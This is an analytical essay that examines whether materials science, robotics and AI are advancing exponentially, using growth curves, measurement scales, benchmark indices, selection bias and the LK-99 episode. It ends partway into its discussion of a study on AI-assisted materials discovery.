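# Is technology advancing exponentially? Testing the claims for materials science, robotics and machine learning, and what they imply for an intelligence explosion

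## What do "exponential progress" and "intelligence explosion" mean?

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by a constant percentage per unit of time, so it always takes the same time to double. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI, and each improvement speeds up the next. Writers on technology often link the two ideas. They observe that materials science, robotics and machine learning (in which programs learn from data, and the basis of present-day AI) all produce a stream of breakthroughs, and conclude that technology must be growing exponentially and that an intelligence explosion must be near.

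### The popular argument

Defenders of this argument strengthen it by offering a mechanism. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2001) argued that each stage of technology supplies the tools for building the next, as when computers help engineers design better computers. In the three fields, this would roughly mean that machine learning picks out promising materials, robots make and test them, the best go into better chips and robots, and the better chips train better AI. Kurzweil expected many interacting revolutions, not computing alone, to produce a "singularity", a change so rapid that it ruptures human history. According to Fortune (2026), his 2005 book predicted human-level AI around 2029 and the merging of humans with computers around 2045.

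Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, gave a more recent version in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. He pictured robots that refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to build more robots, chip plants and data centres. He could imagine a major materials breakthrough one year and brain–computer interfaces the next. He called the present use of AI in AI research a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its own successors. By the summer of 2026, both Altman and Elon Musk were saying that the singularity had begun, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), although humans still chose the research goals and checked the results.

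In an essay written with the help of the AI model Claude, Jim Shimabukuro (2026) reports that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubled about every seven months for six years, and lately about every four. He says materials science shows the same pattern, citing the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in California, and a policy paper arguing that such laboratories could cut discovery times from decades to months. Neither provides a doubling time. The A-Lab runs around the clock and may be a real advance, but a single laboratory has no growth rate, and the policy paper's claim is a forecast. Shimabukuro is more convincing when he points out that doubters' lists of things AI could not do have tended to go out of date within a couple of doublings. This is a reason to expect more fast progress in AI, but only a weak reason to expect it in alloys and ceramics.

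The argument runs together three claims:

- Each of the three fields is growing exponentially.
- The fields are accelerating, in the sense that their growth rates are themselves rising.
- Growth of this kind makes an intelligence explosion likely.

Taken strictly, the first two claims cannot both be true of the same quantity over the same period, because a growth rate cannot be both constant and rising. Some people accept one claim and reject another. The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology has, but doubts that this will lead to an intelligence explosion. The AI researcher François Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, rejected even the first claim, arguing that science advances roughly linearly although the resources going into it grow exponentially.

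### Four growth curves

In everyday speech, "exponential" often just means "fast". Technically, it describes the shape of the growth, so something can grow exponentially at 1% a year. The table shows a quantity that starts at 100 under four kinds of growth, where t is the number of years elapsed.

| Kind of growth | Formula | Start | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 + 7t | 100 | 170 | 240 | 310 |
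| Exponential | 100 × 1.07^t | 100 | 197 | 387 | 761 |
| Hyperbolic | 100 / (1 − t/40) | 100 | 133 | 200 | 400 |
| Logistic | 1000 / (1 + 9 × 1.07^(−t)) | 100 | 179 | 301 | 458 |

Linear growth adds the same amount each year, here 7, so its percentage growth rate keeps falling, from 7% at the start to a little over 2% after thirty years.

A quantity that grows exponentially is multiplied by the same factor each year. At 7% a year, it doubles about every ten years. (Dividing 70 by the percentage gives a good estimate of the doubling time in years.) Over thirty years, it grows from 100 to about 200, then 400, then almost 800.

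Under hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the last. In the table's example, the first doubling takes twenty years, the next ten, then five, then two and a half. The intervals keep halving and add up to forty years, at which point the formula gives infinity. Growth starts at only 2.5% a year, so the curve is still well below the exponential one at year 30 and overtakes it only in year 37. A hyperbolic curve that started at 7% a year would reach infinity after about fourteen years.

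Logistic growth follows an S-curve with a ceiling, here 1,000. It stays close to the exponential curve at first (179 against 197 after ten years), then falls behind because its growth rate drops as it approaches the ceiling.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how these curves are related. The first three follow from a single equation, dA/dt = kA^r, where A is the level of some capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, k is a constant, and r measures how strongly the present level feeds back into further growth. If r is 0, the speed doesn't depend on the level, and growth is linear. If r is between 0 and 1, growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential. If r is 1, doubling the level doubles the speed, and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic. The logistic curve subtracts a term, kA²/K, from the exponential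 case. This term is negligible at first but stops growth when A reaches the ceiling K.

Ord also points out that this scheme leaves out growth that is faster than any ordinary exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date. For example, the equation dA/dt = A log A gives a double exponential, whose doubling time keeps shrinking. So a shrinking doubling time does not by itself show that growth is hyperbolic. A good hyperbolic fit also doesn't mean that anything will become infinite. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes it will; the usual view is that the formula may describe part of the path well but must fail before the critical date.

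### Logarithmic plots and the meaning of acceleration

The exponential, the hyperbolic and the first half of the logistic are hard to tell apart on an ordinary chart because they all bend upwards. The logistic curve in the table keeps getting steeper for more than thirty years, until it passes 500, even though its percentage growth rate falls from the start. Someone who saw only the upward bend could not tell that the curve had a ceiling.

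These kinds of growth are easier to tell apart on a logarithmic plot, where equal vertical distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from 100 to 200 is as tall as the step from 400 to 800. Exponential growth becomes a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. Linear growth bends towards the horizontal, hyperbolic growth bends upwards, and logistic growth starts out nearly straight and then flattens. Real data scatter around any curve, so a statistical test is needed to tell whether a bend is more than noise.

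Kurzweil's example of Internet growth shows how a chart with a linear scale can hide the early stages of exponential growth. In the 1980s the Internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million in two years, and everyone noticed. Both periods had two doublings in two years, so they have the same slope on a logarithmic plot, but the second began with a thousand times as many nodes.

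"Acceleration" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the yearly gain or to the growth rate. A quantity that starts at 100 and grows at 7% a year gains 7 in its first year and about 50 in its thirtieth. The yearly gain rises in all exponential growth, even though the growth rate stays constant. Saying that progress is accelerating therefore adds to the claim that it is exponential only if the growth rate is rising, so that the doubling time is getting shorter.

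Kurzweil made this stronger claim too, for computing. He plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculating machines and found that the line curved upwards even on a logarithmic scale, which is acceleration in the strict sense. The doubling time was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years up to 1966, and about one year by 2001. But this is one data series for one technology, and Kurzweil extends the claim to "all of technology" based much more on his theory of evolution than on comparable data. When he applied the law to nanotechnology, in The Christian Science Monitor's *Expect exponential progress*, he claimed that capability doubles about every year, which is plain exponential growth.

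He recognizes that individual technologies follow S-curves, but argues that a new method takes over as the old one nears its limit, so the chain of S-curves adds up to a continuing exponential. This may well describe computing, where he counts five successive methods. But the forecast for any other field then depends on a successor arriving in time, and fitting a curve to the current method doesn't show whether one will.

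An exponential curve has no distinct steep phase, although Kurzweil describes the singularity as the "nearly vertical phase" of exponential growth. Only a curve like the hyperbola approaches vertical at a particular date. Where an exponential curve looks steep depends on where the chart ends. After sixty years, the 7% example reaches almost 5,800. On a chart tall enough to show that, the first thirty years lie near the bottom, though they looked dramatic on their own. Altman correctly writes that the curve always looks vertical ahead and flat behind.

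### What materials science does

Materials science studies how a substance's composition and internal structure determine its properties, and uses that knowledge to develop better materials, such as metals, ceramics, plastics and semiconductors. The work has roughly five stages. In prediction, researchers work out, usually by computer, that some arrangement of atoms should be stable and useful. In synthesis, they make the material in a laboratory, which can fail even when the prediction was sound. In testing, they check whether the sample has the desired property and keeps it under heat, strain or repeated charging. Scale-up turns a recipe for grams into an affordable, consistent process for tonnes. In use, a manufacturer designs the material into a product and people buy it. Projects often go back a stage or two, and many stop before the end. As Shimabukuro describes it, the A-Lab covers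 the first three stages: software proposes compounds, and robotic arms make and test them. Materials differ most from software in scale-up and use. The roboticist Rodney Brooks notes that going from one copy of a program to thousands requires little from supply chains and few raw materials if the machines to run it already exist. Every kilogram of a new alloy requires both. The claim that "materials science is growing exponentially" is therefore incomplete without a named stage, since predictions could rise tenfold without any increase in the number of new materials in use.

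### Good's intelligence explosion

The British mathematician Irving John Good introduced the idea of an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting explosion would leave human intelligence far behind. Ord observes that the argument tacitly relies on repetition, with the first system building a second, the second a third, and so on. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). That forecast was wrong, but the error does not affect the logic of his argument.

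Good's definition concerns only the design of intelligent machines and what happens when the machines take it over. It doesn't specify a growth curve or refer to progress in other fields. Later writers have added speed to the definition. For example, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Alan Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI advances into months or less, and contrasts it with the "rapid but largely steady progress" of recent years. On that definition, an explosion would be a departure from steady exponential growth, however fast that growth is.

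Not everyone distinguishes the two terms. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI, faster each time, "resulting in exponential growth in AI capabilities". But if each round brings a similar proportional gain and takes less time than the one before, growth is faster than exponential. And if exponential growth were enough, a straight line on a logarithmic plot of AI capabilities would show that an intelligence explosion had already started.

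### Two opposite inferences about materials

People draw opposite conclusions about an intelligence explosion from the state of materials science. Some infer from rapid progress in materials that an explosion is coming. They may see the breakthroughs as a sign of a general acceleration that will include AI, or as a cause of faster AI progress, since better materials can make better chips. Both arguments require evidence that materials research has sped up at a stage that matters to AI.

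Slow materials research might leave an explosion in AI possible while delaying much of its effect on the physical world. Some people argue that it rules out an explosion altogether, because AI runs on chips, and developing the materials, building the factories and making the chips takes years however clever the designer is. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that sceptics often focus on hardware in this way, and replies that AI might improve dramatically through better software on existing chips. Chan and colleagues also distinguish software, which a company can use in its own research almost at once, from hardware, which has years-long construction cycles. They do mention the supply of specialized materials, but as a possible brake on how quickly even superhuman AI could transform the rest of technology.

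## What should be counted, and on what scale?

Anyone claiming exponential growth needs to name the quantity being measured as well as the stage of the work, and the choice of quantity can decide the answer. For half a century the number of transistors on a chip grew exponentially, doubling about every two years. Clancy's review *Are ideas getting harder to find?* reports that the research effort behind those doublings grew nearly twentyfold over the same period. Because the growth rate of transistor counts stayed constant, growth per unit of research effort fell by about 95%.

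People can disagree about whether progress is slowing even when they look at the same data. US corn yields rose from roughly 100 bushels per acre in 1980 to roughly 150 in 2008, while agricultural research effort stayed roughly constant. Yields grew by a steady 1.5 bushels or so a year, but the percentage growth rate fell from 1.5% a year to 1.0%. The economists Bloom and colleagues, whose work Clancy reviews, use percentages and count this fall as evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. Their critics use bushels and see no decline. Bloom and colleagues use percentages because, in standard models of economic growth, income grows by a constant percentage only if technology does too.

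### From inputs to use

Measures of progress form a ladder, from what goes into research up to what people do with the results.

| Rung | Materials science | AI | How it can rise without better technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Money, researchers | Money, researchers, computing power | Wages and prices go up |
| Activity | Papers, patents | Papers, patents | More authors write at the same rate |
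| Outputs | New compounds | New models | Most of the additions are of little use |
| Performance | Energy per kilogram, cost per unit | Tasks completed, cost per task | The property that improves is not the one that matters |
| Use | Tonnes sold, products containing the material | Users, revenue, hours saved | The market grows for other reasons |

Inputs are easy to count, but even they need adjusting for wages. Clancy gives an example in which research spending rises from $20 million to $80 million while a scientist's salary rises from $20,000 to $80,000. Spending quadruples, but it would pay for 1,000 scientists at either date. Bloom and colleagues therefore divide spending by wages to get an "effective number of researchers".

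Claims of exponential growth in materials science sometimes come from the activity rung. In *Material definition of humanity*, published on the news site Phys.org, Bradley (2017) reported exponential growth of the scientific literature across the field. The study behind the article, Surwase and Kademani's *Global research trends in materials chemistry* (2017), covers 67,375 papers from 2008 to 2012 and the 493,098 citations to them. Surwase and Kademani broke these totals down by year, continent, country, institution and journal, but did not measure any property of a material, so their result does not show how fast batteries or alloys improved. Five yearly totals are also very few for judging the shape of a curve. At 10% growth a year, a count that starts at 100 reaches 146 in the fifth year, and a straight line between the same endpoints never differs from it by more than 3.

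The number of papers in a field can grow exponentially while the performance of its technology grows only linearly. In an invented example, a battery field publishes 1,000 papers in its first year and 10% more each year after that, while its best cell starts at 200 watt-hours per kilogram and gains 5 a year. After ten years, the field publishes about 2,600 papers a year and the cell stores 250 watt-hours per kilogram. The field now publishes about 520 papers for each watt-hour per kilogram gained, up from 200. Something like this may be common. Clancy reports that scientific papers multiplied over the last century mostly because the number of authors grew equally fast, and that papers per author stayed remarkably stable until about 2000.

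More papers may not mean proportionally more ideas. Clancy describes work by Milojević, who took the same number of phrases from paper titles each year and counted how many were distinct. That number rose from 1900, at varying rates, but has fallen since 2005. Because each year's sample is the same size, the total number of ideas could still be rising, but more slowly than the number of papers.

Patents are on the same rung, and researchers have checked them against performance. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, took 28 technologies with known rates of improvement (for solar panels, the rise in watts per dollar) and looked for features of their patents that went with faster improvement. One strong predictor was how often other patents cited a technology's patents within three years of publication, with a correlation of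 0.76. They also tested the number of patents, as a proxy for effort, but none of the eight regression models in their *Correction* (2016) uses it. According to *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), the most reliable indicator is the centrality, in the whole US patent citation network, of the patents a technology cites. Patents can therefore indicate the pace of improvement, but mainly through their citations, which a count of filings leaves out.

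One output that has grown exponentially is the number of new chemical substances reported each year. It has doubled about every 16 years since 1800, according to *Spaces of mathematical chemistry*, and at that rate it would grow almost 6,000-fold in two centuries. Chemists sustained this growth with a simple routine. They rarely combine more than three starting materials, and one of them is usually a compound they already understand well. But the count gives a successful drug the same weight as a compound that appeared in one paper and never again.

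Most people probably mean performance when they talk about progress. In support of the popular claim, Basnet and Magee (2017) note in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* that many technologies do improve exponentially, though at widely varying rates. But a performance measure tracks only one property of one kind of thing. Transistor density, for example, doesn't capture gains in energy efficiency. A performance measure also misses switches to something new, as a record of the speed of horses would have missed the car. Usage figures capture such switches, but they also rise when a firm enters a larger market with the same product.

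### Interval and ratio scales

Strictly speaking, a quantity can grow exponentially only if it is measured on a ratio scale, which has a true zero, like kilograms, minutes or dollars. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales, on which equal steps mean equal amounts but the zero is arbitrary. If an oven warms from 10 °C to 20 °C and then to 40 °C, the Celsius reading doubles twice, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 50, 68 and 104, and neither rise is a doubling. On both scales the second rise is twice as large as the first, since 20 is twice 10 and 36 is twice 18. But neither scale supports a percentage growth rate, which a claim of exponential growth requires.

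An ordinal scale, such as a league table, holds less information than either of these because it gives only the order. Any relabelling that keeps the order is equally valid, so "faster" and "slower" have no meaning on this scale.

Test scores are on a ratio scale when they count correct answers, because a score of zero means none and 60% is twice 30%. They may not be when they are used to measure ability. Suppose an AI system answers a third of the questions on a test in the first year, half in the second and two thirds in the third. An equally valid way to report these results is as the odds of success, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one.

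| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4, if the pattern holds | Year 5, if the pattern holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 1 |
| Odds | 1:2 | 1:1 | 2:1 | 4:1 | 8:1 |

The score rises linearly, by a sixth each year, while the odds rise exponentially, doubling each year. Both rows describe the same system over the first three years. The two trends first differ in the fourth year, when odds of 4:1 correspond to a score of 80% but the straight line gives 83%. If the odds keep doubling, the score follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. The same three results therefore fit a straight line, an exponential and the middle of an S-curve.

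The growth laws that Ord classifies depend on the scale in the same way. In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, exponential growth has r = 1, but log A then grows linearly, with r = 0. Even the hyperbola A = 100/(1 − t/40) becomes a straight line, falling to zero in year 40, if one plots 1/A instead. One might do so if A measured reliability and 1/A the error rate.

### Does AI capability have a y-axis?

The most thorough version of this objection for AI is Gregory Lewis's (2026) Effective Altruism Forum essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. Lewis starts with two popular charts that people use to summarise AI progress in general. One shows the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rising in nearly a straight line, and the other shows the time horizon rising exponentially. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system completes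 in half of its attempts. Lewis argues that the two charts show the same thing on different vertical axes, and that neither axis measures capability.

His argument depends on two inferences that any measurement requires. The first is from the test result to the trait being tested, and the second is from that trait to whatever people care about. A claim about order is still fairly reliable after both inferences. If Alice scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test and Bob scores 4, Alice is probably better at maths. A claim about size requires both inferences to be almost exact, and nobody would conclude that Alice is 50% better. Sometimes the inferences are that exact. A person who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds, for example, is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. But the inferences are usually less exact. Running speed is measurable on a ratio scale and helps a footballer, but a player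 who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football.

The ECI shows how much work the first step can involve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, builds the index from 41 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. No single benchmark covers the whole range, because weak models score near 0% on the hard ones and strong models near 100% on the easy ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join them up with the formula

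score = σ(α(C − D)).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how sharply the benchmark separates models with capabilities close to D. The link function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference between capability and difficulty into a score between 0 and 1. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores.

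With a slope of 1, an AI model scores 27% if its capability is one unit below a benchmark's difficulty, 50% if the two are equal, and 88% if its capability is two units above. A rise from 27% to 50% therefore counts as one unit of capability, and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Lewis points out that these sizes come from the link function, which converts the gap between capability and difficulty into a score and which the researchers chose by convention. A different function would give different sizes, and the data give little basis for choosing between them. When Ho and colleagues replaced the S-shaped function with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the statistical model explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% before.

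Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear and writes in its FAQ that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. But on the original version of the index, the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 was possibly twice that between GPT-3 and GPT-4, even though many people had found the later step less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that sparse data on the older models may explain the mismatch, or that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change harder to notice. Lewis' explanation is that the index's intervals were never guaranteed to match people's sense of how large an improvement is.

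Percentage growth in the ECI means even less, because its zero point is arbitrary. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, a rise of 15%. On the original scale, the rise was 35% or 46%, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is compared.

The link function may not distort the chart much by itself, since Lewis concedes that other reasonable choices would leave its broad shape unchanged. He is more worried that the benchmarks change along with the models. Designers write new tests to distinguish between current models, so scores over time reflect the designers' choices as well as the models' progress. The formula can separate the two only by assuming that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve, apart from being shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, we can recover only the order of the models.

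### Why the two charts are nearly the same

METR, the organisation behind the time horizon, fits almost the same formula:

probability of success = σ(α(log h − log t)).

Here t is the time a human needs for the task and h is the system's time horizon. When t equals h, the difference between their logarithms is zero and the system succeeds half the time. The logarithm of h corresponds to capability in the ECI formula, and the logarithm of t to difficulty. Each equal step in capability therefore multiplies the horizon by the same factor.

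This alone would not make the two charts match, since they use different tests. But Ho and colleagues compared the models that appear in both and found that

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

fits well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). By this formula, the horizon doubles whenever C rises by 0.19. Epoch AI's own rule of thumb, from the launch of the rescaled index, is a doubling for every 5 points, which is about the same amount. A series of models with ECI scores of 130, 135, 140, 145 and 150 would then have horizons in the ratio 1:2:4:8:16. The scores make a straight line and the horizons an exponential. Anyone who cites the ECI chart against exponential progress, or the horizon chart for it, is citing a choice of axis.

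Lewis thinks the logarithm of the horizon is closer to what people mean by capability, mainly because large ratios of time may reflect modest differences in skill. The time a person needs for a task seems to rise very steeply as the task gets harder relative to their ability. For example, METR's own engineers did tasks from its codebase about ten times faster than the outside programmers it had hired for comparison, but few people would call them ten times better programmers. The length of a "two-hour task" therefore also depends on who does it.

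He also offers a reductio: if capability were proportional to the horizon, the upgrade from Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 293 minutes, to Opus 4.6, with 719, would be a bigger advance than everything in the history of AI up to Opus 4.5. Estimates of long horizons are very uncertain, and on the stricter 80% horizon the upgrade comes to only about 40% of everything before it. More importantly, any quantity that more than doubles gains more in that step than in its whole past, and nobody finds this absurd for transistor counts. The reductio works only for people who already have a sense of how big the steps in capability were. It is a good argument against equating the horizon with capability, but it doesn't show that the horizon's own growth is unreal.

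The charts are related, which also makes their agreement weaker evidence of acceleration. Both bent upwards in 2024, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports acceleration on three of four metrics. Lewis suggests that the measures may share a distortion, because both moved at about that point from easier tests to harder ones that separate models more sharply. In the ECI data, benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. He acknowledges that a real acceleration would also fit these data.

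### Measures that escape the problem

Physical quantities, prices and durations all have true zeros, so if a battery's energy per kilogram doubles, it doubles in any unit, and a claim that it grows exponentially can be true or false. An exponential trend also stays exponential under some changes of measure. If cost per unit falls by a constant percentage each year, then units per dollar rise by a constant percentage.

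Even when progress is measured in physical units, we have to choose which number to plot. Refining a metal from 99% purity to 99.9% and then 99.99% adds less purity at each step, but reduces the impurities tenfold each time. For a chipmaker whose yield depends on the impurities, the impurity level is the useful number to plot. No application settles the choice in this way for general AI capability.

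Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, an earlier essay that Lewis draws on, lists time horizons among the AI measures with natural units, along with agents' profits and studies of how much faster people work with AI. Lewis would accept that minutes are a ratio scale, but he objects to inferring anything else from them. He notes that while the horizon rose from about one hour to about five in 2025–26, the effect of AI help on software engineers in METR's studies went from a 20% slowdown to, with many caveats, a 20% speed-up. Time saved is the better measure of productivity, though it is harder to collect.

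Lewis prefers economic indicators because they "stink the least". Revenue has a true zero, and people care about it directly. But a proper scale doesn't justify extrapolating a trend. One reader replied that, on this measure, Anthropic would earn as much as the rest of the world economy in about three years if the trend continued.

Even if benchmark scores show only order, Vaintrob accepts using them to rank models loosely and to record milestones, such as the date when a system first does a particular task. She rejects claims that a model is "halfway to superhuman" and any conclusions drawn from the shape of the score curve. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of about 300 hard mathematics problems, a 20-point jump might reflect a general advance in mathematics or one new skill that happened to solve 60 similar problems. Even the ranking can be unreliable if one model does better on the easier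 problems and another on the hardest.

Stretching the vertical axis of a chart also leaves horizontal distances unchanged. If one company's model reached a given score eight months after another's, the gap is still eight months. The computing power needed to match an earlier result doesn't depend on the vertical scale either. Ho and colleagues looked for later models that reached roughly the same capability as earlier ones with less training compute, the computation used to build a model. They found yearly reductions ranging from twofold to four-hundredfold, with a median of about tenfold, so the estimate is very rough even though the quantity is meaningful.

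### Linear progress from exponential resources

Some people think AI is advancing steadily but not exponentially, because capability grows with the logarithm of resources and resources grow exponentially. If C = a + k log R, and R grows as e^(gt), then C rises linearly, by k × g every year. This view resembles Chollet's claim about science as a whole. It also implies that if the growth rate of resources fell to a third of its present value, progress would slow to a third of its present speed but would not stop.

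There is fairly good evidence that capability rises with the logarithm of computing power. Ho and colleagues' data roughly fit this pattern for training compute, and *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reports it in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Chess programs gained 37.6 Elo rating points a year while their computing power grew by 38% a year, and a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more points.

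But Elo is itself a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten (counting a draw as half a win). A gain of 242 points therefore multiplies the odds by four. Measured in odds, chess programs improved exponentially, by about 24% a year, and ten times the computing power multiplied the odds by four. Ho and colleagues' two formulas together imply that ten times the training compute multiplies the time horizon by about four, or by anything from three to five and a half depending on which family of models is used to estimate k. So describing these gains as linear, because returns to computing power are logarithmic, depends on the choice of scale as much as describing them as exponential does. The weather result is harder to explain this way, because its unit is not a modelling choice. Ten times the computing power improves a three-day temperature forecast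 by a third of a degree.

Progress relies on growing resources whichever scale is used. If computing power stopped growing, the part of progress that comes from it would stop too, and would show as a flat line on any scale. Ho and colleagues estimate that with training compute held fixed, better algorithms would still add about 0.3 units of capability a year, a little over half of the recent pace, though their range runs from 0.1 to 0.5.

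## Why do lists of breakthroughs mislead, and what is a fairer sample?

Most people form their view of technological progress from the news rather than from data series. A well-informed reader could easily list twenty impressive results from the past year in materials, robotics and AI. Even if every entry is accurate, the list is a poor guide to the growth rate because its entries were selected for being impressive.

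### From the laboratory to the reader

Researchers mostly publish what worked. In *Capturing chemical intuition in synthesis of metal-organic frameworks* (2019), Moosavi, Chidambaram and colleagues wanted to train a machine learning model on failed attempts to make a porous crystal. They had to reconstruct a typical series of failures themselves because chemists usually don't report them. Universities and companies then write press releases about some of the published papers, editors pick a few of these to cover, and readers share the stories that surprise them. Hardly anyone checks years later what became of the results.

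In an invented example, a field starts 1,000 projects in a year and half of them succeed. If researchers publish 80% of the successes and 10% of the failures, the journals contain 400 successes and 50 failures, an apparent success rate of 89%. If press offices then promote a tenth of the published successes and none of the failures, the public hears about 40 successes. Nobody has lied, but the public can't tell whether those 40 came from 100 projects or 10,000.

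The filters would distort an estimate of growth less if they never changed. If 8% of successes became news every year, as in this example, stories would grow as fast as successes. But a field that attracts investors also attracts press officers and journalists. If they promote a fifth of the published successes instead of a tenth, the number of stories doubles to 80 even if the laboratories produce no more successes than before.

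### More attempts, more breakthroughs

Even if the filters stay constant, a growing list of breakthroughs may reflect only a growing amount of research. Suppose a field produces 1,000 results a year and commentators call 1% of them, or ten, breakthroughs. If output grows by 7% a year, the field will produce about 1,970 results a year after a decade, and 1% of that is about 20. The yearly count of breakthroughs will have roughly doubled, although each result is no more likely to be one than before.

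The extra breakthroughs may be real and may benefit society. But if the number of researchers has also doubled, each one is producing breakthroughs at the same rate as before. The list provides no evidence that better tools are making research more productive, which is the kind of feedback Kurzweil's argument depends on.

Records mislead in a similar way. A record can only stay the same or improve, and more attempts make an improvement more likely even if the typical attempt never gets better. Suppose each attempt at a new material gives a strength drawn at random from a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10.

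| Attempts so far | Average strength | Expected best so far |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 115 |
| 100 | 100 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 132 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 139 |

How fast the record rises depends on how common extreme results are. If results follow a bell curve, each tenfold increase in attempts raises the record by less than the last. If extreme results are more common than that, each tenfold increase might double the record, and exponential growth in attempts would produce exponential growth in the record. So even a perfectly exponential series of records doesn't show that researchers are getting better at finding materials.

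Counting new records is no better as evidence. If a field makes the same number of equally promising attempts each year, the chance of a new record is 1 in 2 in the second year, 1 in 10 in the tenth and 1 in 50 in the fiftieth. If attempts grow by 7% a year, the chance levels off at about 6.5%, which is the latest year's share of all attempts to date. A journalist following 100 such properties could report six or seven records every year indefinitely.

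Lists of records also accumulate errors, because a mistaken measurement is more likely to set a record if it is too high. Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, are an example. *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (Habamahoro, Bontke and colleagues, 2023) lists five materials that successively held the record for the highest temperature at which a superconductor works, from 1994 to early 2023, all under very high pressure. Nature has since retracted the papers that reported the two highest temperatures.

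### LK-99

On 22 July 2023, Sukbae Lee, Ji-Hoon Kim and colleagues in South Korea announced that LK-99, a lead phosphate mineral with copper in place of some of the lead, was a superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure. They reported that it stayed superconducting up to about 400 K, or 127 °C. Every known superconductor needs either severe cold or enormous pressure, so one that needed neither could transform power lines, magnets and electronics.

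They had several pieces of evidence. A video showed a sample partly floating above a magnet. The sample's electrical resistance dropped sharply near 400 K, and its magnetic response changed at about the same temperature. It also repelled magnetic fields strongly, and its voltage jumped as they increased the current. Within days the claim had spread across social media, along with videos of floating specks, many of them fake. Shares in some Korean and Chinese technology companies rose briefly.

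The apparent superconductivity turned out to come from copper sulfide, an impurity that forms when LK-99 is made by the original recipe. Copper sulfide changes its crystal structure as it cools past about 385 K, and its resistance falls a thousandfold or more. In August 2023, Zhu, Wu and colleagues measured pure copper sulfide and a mixture of it with LK-99 (*First order transition in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O (0.9<x<1.1) containing Cu2S*). The mixture's resistance dropped at the temperature that Lee's team had reported, but not to zero. *Synthesis and characterisation of LK-99*, from the same month, noted that no experiment had yet reproduced the superconductivity.

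Habamahoro and colleagues, at the University of Houston, later went through the evidence point by point. They made two samples that contained copper sulfide, one that didn't, and one of pure copper sulfide. Each of the electrical and magnetic transitions appeared in the pure copper sulfide and in at least one of the contaminated samples. The clean sample showed none of them and barely conducted electricity. The voltage jumped because the current heated the sample until the copper sulfide changed structure. In the video, the heavy end of the sample never left the magnet, which the group took as evidence against superconductivity. The reported repulsion of magnetic fields was stronger than even a perfect superconductor could produce.

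A list of breakthroughs compiled in the last week of July 2023 would probably have had LK-99, a claimed room-temperature superconductor, at the top. Laboratories refuted the claim within weeks, partly because it was so important and partly because testing it required no high-pressure equipment. Few claims in materials science attract dozens of laboratories in their first month. Even for LK-99, a count of papers would have been misleading, because theorists published many papers on both sides while almost all the experiments went against the claim.

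### The 44% figure

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a paper that seemed to avoid most of these problems. It described a large American company that gave 1,018 scientists an AI tool for designing materials. The company had supposedly introduced the tool in three waves from May 2022, assigning teams to waves at random so that those still waiting could serve as a comparison group. The paper reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes. The best scientists nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little.

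If real, this would have been excellent evidence, because the study had a comparison group and followed discoveries through to prototypes. Futurism reports that The Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic covered the findings, and that the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu called the paper "fantastic".

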